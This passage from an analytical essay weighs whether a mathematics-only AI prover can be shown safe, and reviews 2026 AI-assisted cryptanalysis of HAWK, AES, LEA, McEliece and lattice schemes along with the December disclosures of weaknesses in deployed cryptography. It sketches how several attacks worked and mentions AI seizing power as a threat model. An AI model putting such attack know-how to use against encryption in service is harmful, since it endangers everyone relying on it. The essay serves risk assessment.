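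Auditors could test whether reviewers recognise dangerous answers by planting some, such as known attacks on old encryption schemes disguised as ordinary theorems, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers caught all of 300 randomly chosen examples, we could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1% of answers of that kind. They might do much worse with a new kind of attack, which is the kind a good prover would be most likely to find. The developer would also need records of who received each answer and when, since recognising a dangerous answer doesn't help if an attacker has already seen it.

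Evidence about the *damage* an answer can do might come from capability tests. Clymer and colleagues describe a method in which testers work out how somebody could cause harm with a system, then design safer "proxy tasks" that the system would have to be able to do first. The developer then trains the system on those tasks and checks that it still fails. Easier versions of the tasks show how far the system is from being dangerous. For a prover, an easier version could be factoring a shorter key. A system that can factor 200-digit numbers but not 300-digit ones might seem comfortably far from factoring a real key, which has 617 digits.

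But that margin could disappear suddenly, because a new mathematical idea may work for keys of every length. Customers also may not want a prover too weak to find anything important. The developer would therefore need a second kind of evidence, such as an inventory of the systems that rely on each mathematical problem and an estimate of how long it would take to replace their encryption.

A safety case needs the claim about *other people's provers* because of situations like that of the five governments tempted to break into each other's networks, where restraint by one government barely reduces the risk. Clymer and colleagues count a developer's systems as the cause of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without them. If the break-ins led to a war, none of the five provers would count as its cause, and all five safety cases could succeed. Ruling out such a war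 would require evidence about what rivals can do, or an agreement between them to share what they find, and no single developer could provide either.

### Whether this is too much to ask of a builder

Long notes that safety assurance usually focuses on harm from a system's intended use, not from adversarial use. A supporter of mathematics-only AI could add that no builder controls future governments or how quickly banks replace their encryption, so a safety case that covers these things is too broad.

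This is partly right. Long's usual test is what the designer controls. The builder can decide who uses the prover and who sees its answers first, so those decisions belong inside the boundary. The banks and the rival governments belong outside it, but the safety case still has to include assumptions about them, as a lift company assumes a certain standard of electricity supply. Somebody has to check those assumptions before the system runs. The restriction to intended use also excludes less than it seems to, because if an intelligence agency builds a prover to break codes, code-breaking is its intended use.

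Governance specialists could instead write the claims about people in a separate document, such as the conditions of a licence. Supporters of the governance view would presumably prefer this. It would be just as good if the same regulator had to approve both documents before anyone ran the prover, but worse if each document's writers assumed the other document covered the owners.

Perhaps nobody can complete the broad case yet. Westover thinks we don't know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He also worries about the habit of enumerating risks. Both are writing about general-purpose systems, whose motives are a large part of the difficulty.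 A prover with no goals avoids that part, but vouching for its operators is no easier than vouching for the operators of any other system.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a risk case to go with each safety case, so that the system is effectively on trial. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* raises the problem that asking people to argue for safety can encourage motivated reasoning, and a risk case would also help with that. For a mathematics-only AI, the outside experts should include cryptographers, who could try to work out the most damaging questions anyone could ask it.

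If the prover's builders can't complete the broad case, they can't yet claim more than the narrow one, though that wouldn't show the prover is dangerous. How much the missing broad case matters depends on how much damage the answers could do. If the worst theorem could only cost a few banks some money, fairly weak evidence about the operators might be enough. If it could let one government read everyone else's secrets for years, the evidence would have to be much stronger than anything an AI company has so far produced about itself.

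## How much power correct mathematics can give

Pure mathematicians used to take some comfort in thinking that their theorems gave nobody any power. The English number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. He hated war and was pleased to have chosen a subject he considered harmless.

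The atomic bomb undermined Hardy's example of relativity within five years. His example of number theory remained valid until the 1970s, when cryptographers began to protect messages with prime numbers. Another branch of pure mathematics already had a military use when Hardy wrote. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used a theorem about permutations, the ways of rearranging a set, to work out the wiring of the German army's Enigma machine, but his work stayed secret until the 1970s.

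A fast way to factor large numbers would have been a curiosity in 1940 but would be a disaster now. The mathematics hasn't changed, but people now protect their secrets with encryption that relies on nobody having such a method. The power a theorem gives therefore depends less on its depth than on what people have built on the assumption that nobody would find it.

### If strangers could not agree on a secret

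A proof that public-key cryptography is impossible would upset more of these assumptions than almost any other theorem. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo raised the possibility in a 1995 article, "A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity", which describes five worlds we might be living in:

- In Algorithmica, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.
- In Heuristica, some of these problems have hard cases, but the cases people actually come across are easy.
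- In Pessiland, hard cases are common, but nobody can make up a hard problem together with its solution.
- In Minicrypt, there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but there is no public-key encryption.
- In Cryptomania, there is public-key encryption too.

Nobody has proved which world is ours. In the first three, nearly all cryptography fails. Two people who have met can still share a random key as long as the message and use it once, but this isn't workable for the internet. AI Frontiers reports a broad consensus among specialists that we live in one of the last two. There are many ways to scramble data, and it would be surprising if every one of them could be undone. Public-key encryption needs a much rarer kind of scramble, with a hidden structure that lets one person reverse it, and mathematicians know only a handful of these.

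In Minicrypt, two people who already share a key can still use it to encrypt and decrypt their messages with a symmetric cipher. Hash functions also still work. They turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint.

Digital signatures also survive, even though they use public keys. In a scheme Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, the signer picks 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes a hash of each number. To sign a document, the signer computes its 256-bit fingerprint and reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with the published list, but a forger would have to reverse the hash function to find the others. Each list can safely be used for only one signature, so later schemes combine many lists.

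However, two strangers could no longer agree on a secret while somebody listened. They could make an eavesdropper do somewhat more work than they did themselves, but security requires a far larger gap. AI Frontiers describes how the web might adapt, with everybody sharing a key with a trusted intermediary, perhaps on a card like a phone's SIM. The intermediary would issue a new key for each visit to a website. It could then read everything, and a government could order it to. It would help to split the job among five providers in different countries, so that any three could construct a key together but fewer could not, though users would still have to trust somebody.

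This complicates the argument about operators' power, because a published proof that we live in Minicrypt would give power mainly to intermediaries and governments, not to the prover's operators. The operators would gain most by keeping the proof secret, and even then only if it came with a method fast enough to use.

Breaking a scheme that people already use is a much smaller mathematical achievement than proving a general impossibility result, but it could do more harm in the first week. Secure signature schemes can exist in Minicrypt, but that doesn't protect a phone whose manufacturer signs updates with RSA. If somebody learned to factor quickly, an attacker could sign a malicious update for that phone. The manufacturer could then switch to another scheme, but no change of scheme would get around a general impossibility result.

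### HAWK

The strongest published evidence that AI can find such breaks is Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). It describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was in the third round of a NIST competition. Experts had examined HAWK for two years.

HAWK uses lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, the user takes a simple lattice and disguises it with a secret change of coordinates. The public key describes the disguised lattice, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. The mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could instead search a lattice with about half as many dimensions. This would be enormously faster, because the search time grows exponentially with the dimension. But they didn't have the symmetry,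 and they said the result did not affect HAWK as things stood.

Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, found the attack. Several copies of the model worked together in a sealed environment with published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea too early, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about keeping track of ideas and choosing software.

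The Hacker News, a cybersecurity site, gives Anthropic's estimates for three key sizes. HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers offered as a target, and they proposed the other two for real use. The estimates count basic operations, in slightly different units for HAWK-256 than for the other two.

| Version | Cost before | Cost after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | about 67 million times |
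| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 8 × 10³¹ times |

The attack on HAWK-256 runs in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. It produces a working key, which the software tests by signing a message. Attacking the other two sizes is still far from feasible.

Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which slightly overstates it. The exponents for the two proposed sizes fall by 28% and 37%, while the size of the blocks an attacker has to process in one stage of the search roughly halves. Even so, the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, a day after the announcement, because larger keys would have made it uncompetitive.

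### AES and other ciphers

Anthropic's second result concerns AES, the symmetric cipher that protects most of the world's stored and transmitted data. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts usually attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best known attack of its type on the seven-round version.

The attack works from both ends of the cipher towards the middle. The attacker stores a huge table of intermediate values computed from one end, then computes values from the other end and looks for a match. At one stage, earlier versions had to try all 256 possibilities for an unknown value and look up each one. The model found a fingerprint that stays the same whatever that value is, so a single look-up is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other speedups make up for this, and Anthropic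 estimates the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before.

The attack is still impractical because the attacker must persuade the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice under one key. At a trillion messages a second, this would take more than a trillion years. Nobody has run the attack from start to finish. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's code recovers a whole key only from a miniature cipher, and the company projected the speed of the full attack from measurements of its parts.

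The model's first runs ended with a report that AES was too hard. The researcher replied with a few short, badly spelled messages that told the model to stop looking for easy findings and contained no mathematics. The model produced the attack after about a week and a billion tokens of output. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right.

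A less famous result, on the cipher LEA, may be more impressive. LEA has 24 rounds and is designed for small, low-powered devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, and Anthropic was still working out exactly what the model had found.

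A company chose these successes, so a test with a fixed list of targets is a useful check. *CryptanalysisBench* (Dunkelman, Ronen and Tramèr, 2026) divides its 191 tasks into schemes with known practical breaks, schemes without any, and a challenge set of ciphers in production use. The second group also includes weakened variants, and each of the five models broke between 24 and 61 of these. The models also found an error in the published security proof of the KINDI scheme. The paper's results summary mentions no break in the challenge set.

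In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents produce large numbers of mostly worthless ideas and kept only those that survived exact tests and human review. These showed that eight published constructions fail at something their designers claim. In one electronic voting protocol, for example, coerced voters cannot hide how they voted. In every case, the mistake lay in how the designers had used a hard problem, and the problem itself remained hard. Finding such mistakes is valuable, but it falls far short of breaking all public-key cryptography.

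### McEliece

In August 2026, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues described a more fundamental attack on McEliece, the encryption scheme that had survived almost fifty years of scrutiny, in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (2026). McEliece's public key is a large table of zeros and ones that conceals an error-correcting code, a structure for repairing garbled messages. The table is supposed to look random to anyone without the private key, but the attack can distinguish it from a random table.

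Recognising a public key does not decrypt a message, and the designers of Classic McEliece, the modern version, never claimed that its public keys could not be recognised. Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, puts the estimate for recognising one at between 2¹¹⁴ and 2¹²⁴ operations, depending on the size of the key. This makes it the first attack of its kind to need fewer operations than the best general method for decrypting a message without the key. It would also need between 13 and 380 exabytes of memory. Ghoshal and colleagues extended their method to decryption, but part of that extension rests on unproved assumptions, and they described the computation required as far beyond practical reach.

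This is only partly an AI achievement, though people have listed it as one. According to the paper's disclosure, as Ivezic reports it, the main results came from human trial and error after a failed attempt to build something else. AI then checked the results, drafted some of the proofs, coded experiments and improved the efficiency analysis.

Other researchers soon tried to use the method to recover keys. *Bit Operation Cost of “Holdout” Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026) estimates that this would take between about 2¹²⁷ and 2¹⁴⁵ operations, which is below NIST's reference level for every key size. The estimate depends on an assumption about how well the attack's tests work, and it doesn't count the work of moving data in and out of memory. *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* (Apon, 2026) argues that a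 rival proposal would take more than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ operations against the largest keys. With estimates this far apart, a careful organisation might reasonably act before anyone knows how much work an attack would take. Ivezic's *Classic McEliece* (2026) reports that by October Germany's information security agency was advising against new uses of Classic McEliece, although no practical attack existed.

### The lattice papers

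The most alarming target of 2026 was the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for agreeing on keys and for signatures. ML-KEM is already widely used. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that support it.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. One contains a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind these standards for lattices with a particular kind of algebraic structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the lattices get larger.

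An algorithm that is faster on enormous problems does not necessarily give a practical break, because it can be much slower on problems of the size people have. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ n)². When n is 4,096, the old method takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes 2²⁸⁸⁰, so the new method is far better. When n is 256, the old method takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰, so the new method is useless at that size.

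In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the relevant size is fixed at 256, and users get more security by adding components instead of enlarging them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review of the papers by a group of cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". It finds that, on assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest keys in the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are also out of reach.

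The group thought the algorithm would probably improve in the near future, and that the question was whether improvements would make real keys easier to break. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company calling its findings "a limited signal" that structured lattices might turn out to have weaknesses, though it still considered the two standards among the strongest available. The company reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, and its other three papers made it more confident in lattices without the extra structure.

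### What these results are evidence for

The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed the July results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considered the attack on HAWK very meaningful and the one on AES a small step beyond work from 2013. The HAWK attack concerned him because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had bothered to, and he thinks AI excels at this kind of work.

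Green expects public-key schemes to be in more danger than symmetric ciphers. Designers of symmetric ciphers deliberately make them messy, and can often make them messier. A public-key scheme needs a tidy mathematical object with a secret way to reverse the operation, and too few people have studied these objects for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The results from later in the year give his view modest support. The attacks on McEliece and on structured lattices exploit hidden structure, while the attacks on AES and LEA stop well short of the full number of rounds, but none of the public-key attacks defeated keys in use either.

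*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) is more reassuring. It argues that AI is good at recombining existing ideas but weak at building deep new theories, though it allows that this might not last. Relying on that weakness would be a mistake even while it lasts, because recombining existing ideas was enough to finish HAWK.

The trend is also worrying. Anthropic says that language models went from failing against even the most basic ciphers to reaching this level within a year. AI Frontiers gives a reason to expect further progress: an attack either recovers the key or doesn't, so developers can automatically reward a model for succeeding, and they can weaken a cipher until it is just hard enough for the model to learn from.

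All this evidence is about general-purpose models, though, and a mathematics-only AI would lack some of the abilities they used. Mythos Preview began its work on HAWK by extensively reviewing the literature. A prover trained only on formal mathematics could not read van Gent and Pulles's paper unless somebody translated it into formal language. Its operator would also have to know what to ask. A lattice specialist could have asked a good enough prover whether HAWK's lattice had another symmetry, but the person who supervised the attack was not a specialist. A prover might therefore give amateurs less power than a general-purpose model does, but give nearly as much to an intelligence agency that employs specialists.

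People also hear more about successes than failures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. Without that information, we can't tell whether an unbroken scheme has withstood many serious attacks or has never faced one.

None of the attacks described here broke a scheme in use. Rumours in November that AI had broken RSA proved false. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help break an RSA challenge of 896 bits, or 270 digits, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. With the best published method, a 617-digit number would take tens of billions of times more work. The undisclosed findings that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December did concern some systems in use,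 but outsiders can't yet check them.

### What turns a theorem into power

An operator gains power from a theorem if many people depend on what it breaks, rivals don't have the theorem, the victims can't quickly protect themselves, and the operator can carry out the attack. If any one of these conditions is poorly met, the theorem may give the operator almost no power.

A mathematical result's fame is a poor guide to how far its consequences extend. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which one must set many yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. It holds that the work needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever method one uses. Hundreds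 of results in computer science assume it. Impagliazzo and Paturi are among the leaders of an independent review of the proof, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

If the proof is right, it is a major discovery, but it gives nobody any practical power. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a puzzle has to be before the algorithm does more than try every possibility. Even for the better of the algorithm's two versions, the puzzle needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. The attack on HAWK-256 runs in an afternoon, but nobody relied on HAWK.

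*Exclusive possession* may be hard to keep, judging by two cases from 2026. Anthropic published its own refutation of the hypothesis within hours of OpenAI's. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, says that both companies date their discovery to 16 October. A separate team also attacked HAWK by a different mathematical path, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

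If an operator has four rivals, each with an independent 20% chance per year of finding the same result, the chance that the operator is still alone after three years is about 7%. If the rivals use similar models and work on the same famous problems, they may all succeed within weeks. But they might all overlook the same obscure cipher, and then the operator's lead could last. A rival finding the same result does not always protect the victims, either. If two governments each find a way to read everyone's messages and neither says so, they may restrain each other while everyone else remains exposed.

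The *time before repair* ranged from one day for HAWK, which nobody had to replace, to the decade or two that new encryption methods have historically needed. How much a repair helps also depends on whether the break affects signatures or secrecy. Once a bank stops accepting signatures from a broken scheme, new forgeries are worthless, but changing the encryption does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

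The means to exploit a result can be harder to get than the result itself. The operator needs enough computing power, which for McEliece includes exabytes of memory and for the lattice algorithm requires a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. The operator also needs intercepted messages to decrypt. An intelligence agency that already taps cables has these and can use a code-break immediately, whereas a start-up that discovers one has none and would have to break the law to get them. Those who are already powerful therefore gain the most from a theorem, which makes it more worrying that governments can ask for access to a company's models.

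The published results of 2026 all fail at least one of these four tests, most by a wide margin. A practical method for factoring 617-digit numbers would pass all four for years if a large state kept it secret. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved can say how likely such a method is, and it would be rash to treat the failure of the rumours about RSA as evidence that none exists.

### Power without code-breaking

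Mathematics could also give power through a practical method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check, a scenario called Algorithmica. Such a method would break symmetric ciphers as well as public-key ones, and would find the best design for anything whose requirements engineers can state exactly. It could also find proofs, so its owner would soon have many more theorems. This would plausibly be a decisive strategic advantage, but most specialists think no such method exists.

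More ordinary improvements in optimization, such as better ways to schedule factories or route lorries, seem much less dangerous. They save money, but they don't take anything from people who lack them, and competitors who notice the savings have a strong reason to look for the same method.

Better algorithms for AI deserve more concern. Training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly, his method multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n²·⁸¹ steps instead of about n³. Mathematicians have since brought the exponent below 2.38, but the newest methods are faster only for matrices too large for anyone to use.

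If a prover found a training method that needed only a tenth of the computation in practice, the company that owned the prover could build a much stronger general-purpose AI on the chips it already had. Unlike the ability to break a code, this advantage wouldn't disappear when people changed their encryption. It could also bring back the danger that the restriction to mathematics was meant to avoid, which is that a machine seizes power. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet prove in advance how well a large model will learn. Developers find out by running experiments, and a system that only proves theorems can't run them.

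## What happened when AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography in use

Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and on lattices, so other cryptographers could check them. In December 2026 the public learned that AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use and had withheld the details. This is closer than any published result to the situation the two sides argue about.

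A guest commentator in AI Frontiers had predicted on 9 September that intelligence agencies would probably keep such discoveries secret, because they had usually done so when they found a broken algorithm. The essay was mainly about discovering that no public-key encryption is secure, but the reasoning also applies to smaller discoveries.

### From rumour to confirmation

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that speculation about AI and encryption peaked at the end of November, when rumours spread that models were close to settling P versus NP. On 30 November Anthropic published its lattice papers, which concern the standards meant to replace today's encryption and offer no practical attack on those standards.

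Two days later the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, issued a joint statement. They wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes them as saying they reached this assessment "in consultation with these technology companies".

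The NSA sounded more worried in its own notice that day. It announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some cryptography "currently in use". It said these findings, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

ITPro presented this as a disagreement between the NSA and the government, although the NSA had signed both texts. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements were "answering different questions". An attack that nobody can carry out today may still endanger messages that an eavesdropper records today. Suppose a hospital needs four years to change its encryption, and its records must stay secret for twenty. Records it sends just before the change must stay secret until 24 years from now. If an attack becomes practical in ten years, the threat isn't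 immediate, but the hospital is already too late to protect records that are intercepted before the change.

The NSA's advice was mostly familiar. It told the owners of sensitive government networks to list where they use cryptography, move to algorithms it had already approved, and plan to replace equipment that they can't update. A rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases for these networks was already due to take effect on 1 January. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes one security executive as saying that only "the clock" was new. Another said that none of the customer digital certificates their company monitors was post-quantum yet.

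For a day or so it was unclear which discovery the NSA meant in its advisory. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the advisory to Anthropic's lattice papers, while Matishak and Martin wrote that the connection was unclear. This mattered because the NSA was telling people to adopt standards based on lattices, which would have made little sense if lattices had been the problem.

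*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, quotes a US official who said that the warning concerned a different discovery but wouldn't name the companies. On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed this to journalists. He said that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but declined to identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

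On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now planned to finish by the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

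The White House circulated the statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Caputo and colleagues describe the coordination as an attempt to avoid repeating the earlier confusion. An unnamed US official told them that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people didn't need to hoard food.

### Who knew what, and when

Information about the weaknesses reached different groups at different times, and some of them have still received very little.

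| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The weaknesses they had each found, and the methods | "In recent months" |
| US government | What the companies reported | "Promptly" afterwards |
| Cloudflare | "Something", in a briefing | By 2 December |
| Britain's NCSC | Enough to call the discovery new and valid | By 3 December |
| EU governments | Incomplete information | After the US warning |
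| The public | That the weaknesses existed | 2 December |
| The public | Which companies had found them | 5 December |

The NCSC heard about the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said the NSA was the one to ask about who had made the discovery and why the details weren't public. Other allies seem to have heard less. Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, a Serbian news report relaying one by Politico, describes European officials who had to assess the risks and calm the public without reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel asked whether anyone would ever publish the algorithms. He expected the key facts to arrive late, which he called very problematic.

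Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large amount of web traffic, learned something before the public did. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) lists it among eight companies that backed the government's call on 2 December, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* (Robinson, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that day, "Yes, we were briefed on something", adding that it was a big deal and that he couldn't yet give all the details. The day before the official warning, he had told Fortune that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure (Nolan, 2026, *'This isn't over'*). It isn't clear whether he had been briefed by then.

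Knowing early that a code has been broken can be valuable even to somebody who can't decrypt anything. *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell by nearly 12% on the Thursday after the warning, while Cloudflare's shares rose by 15%. Anyone who had bet $10 million against Bitcoin the day before would have made nearly $1.2 million. Landymore reports complaints that Prince was spreading fear, but no evidence that anyone traded on the secret. Still, everyone who gets such a briefing faces that temptation, and the potential profit grows with the importance of the cryptography.

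### How well the prediction did

The NSA announced that the weaknesses existed, and the companies came forward three days later. The commentator in AI Frontiers had warned that a company might be sworn to secrecy and the public might never know. The public did find out, but the commentator was right that the details would stay secret and that intelligence agencies would be among those who held them.

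One reason may be that the companies could recommend new standards which, they said, rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. If all public-key encryption had failed, as in the commentator's main scenario, a warning would have caused more panic and given people less to do about it. So the openness in December is only weak evidence about how governments would handle a more serious discovery.

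The prediction that the public will never find out is also hard to test, because if an agency kept a code-break completely secret, nobody could count it in the prediction's favor. The December case shows that such discoveries don't always stay secret, but not how often they stay secret.

### The case as a success for governance

People who regard dual-use results as a governance problem can find much support in these events. Neither the companies nor the agencies reported any misbehaviour by a model. The models found weaknesses in cryptography because researchers were testing whether they could. Changing the models' motives would not have repaired the weaknesses, which the companies said had always existed. People helped by reporting the weaknesses and telling others to change their encryption.

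By reporting what they found, the companies also gave up a possible advantage in spying. A weakness is most useful to a spy while its victims don't suspect it, and the warning encouraged everyone to switch to stronger encryption, including the people whose messages a spy would most want to read. The NSA gave up the same advantage when it published its notice, even though breaking codes is part of its job. If the agency had cared only about reading foreign messages, it would have had good reason to stay quiet.

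This is some evidence of restraint, but not much. Suppose each company had an independent chance *q* of abusing such a discovery. The chance that neither would is (1 − *q*)², which is 98% if *q* is 1% and 64% if *q* is 20%. Their restraint is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower figure as at the higher one. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 1%, we would need to see about 300 companies in a row show restraint.

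The two companies may also have had unusually good reasons to behave well. They apparently use the affected kinds of cryptography themselves, since they are hurrying to replace them, and a collapse of trust in the internet would hurt their business. A thief or a government that wants to read its opponents' messages has different incentives. The companies' restraint is therefore better evidence of how similar companies would behave than of how operators in general would.

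"Promptly" is also the companies' own description. They withheld the dates that would let anyone else judge whether it is accurate.

### The case as a warning about operators

People who worry about operators' power are concerned mainly that the companies had a choice at all. For an undisclosed period, a few people at each company knew about weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, while the people who relied on it did not. The same companies then advised the government on how serious the threat was and what to tell the public, so the official reassurance was based partly on the word of the firms whose discoveries had made it necessary.

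Clayton wrote that it was "critical" for the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The Associated Press had reported in September that this agreement between President Trump and six technology companies was voluntary. The agreement may well have encouraged the companies to report the weaknesses, but a voluntary promise does little to stop an operator who decides to break it.

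Reporting the weakness to the government did not spread the power to exploit it very widely, either. It extended that power to the NSA, which has the intercepted messages and computing power that a company lacks. The NSA's warning should eventually protect people who change their encryption, but it does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. An agency could therefore sincerely urge everyone to upgrade and still use the weakness to read messages in its archives. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this, and it isn't obvious what evidence there could be.

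People outside the group also had to decide how fast to act without knowing what the weaknesses were. The organisations that knew more set different deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the first half of 2027 for their own systems, and Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* reports that the NCSC's timetable still gave 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for the rest. The companies may have chosen earlier dates because the weaknesses are serious, or only because an AI company can change its systems faster than a health service can, so a bank can't tell from the dates whether 2031 is soon enough.

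The main weakness of this reading is that it shows the operators had a secret but not that the secret gave them much power. The companies and both governments said the threat was not immediate. If so, perhaps nobody could yet use the weaknesses to read a single message. The argument about operators' power depends on results that let their holders escape the courts, voters and newspapers that normally restrain them, and an attack that is still impractical wouldn't do that. But the secrecy that made the companies hard to check in this case would also protect an operator who had found a practical attack.

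### What two separate discoveries imply

If two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, neither could have counted on being the only one for long. This is the best evidence against one operator keeping a lasting advantage. The companies seem to expect more discoveries, since they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

How strong this evidence is depends on whether they found the *same* weaknesses, and they haven't said. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If each company found four weaknesses and two were the same, the same method would suggest a total of 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8, of which the companies had found six. If only one was the same, the estimate would be 16, with nine still to find. (These figures are invented,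 and numbers this small would give a very rough estimate.)

A large overlap would mean that rivals tend to find the same weaknesses, so an operator's lead is short. It would also mean that there may not be many more to find. With no overlap, each company might have held a secret that the other lacked, and there could be many more for the next company to find and keep. However, the two companies' models may have learned from much of the same mathematics, and so may look in the same places. Even a large overlap would then be weak evidence of what a different kind of system could find.

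The December announcements probably shortened any lead as well. The companies kept their methods secret, but they couldn't warn people without revealing that there were weaknesses to find. Suppose a search costs a rival $10 million and success would be worth $100 million. If the rival thinks the search has a 5% chance of success, the expected gain is $5 million, less than the search costs. If the announcements raise its estimate to 50%, the expected gain is $50 million.

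A second discoverer made less difference to the rest of the world than it might have, though, because both companies are American, reported to the same government, and kept their methods secret. Knowledge of such weaknesses was not exclusive to either company, but it was confined to a small group of companies and governments. A researcher in Brussels, for example, could check the findings no more easily than if only one company had made them.

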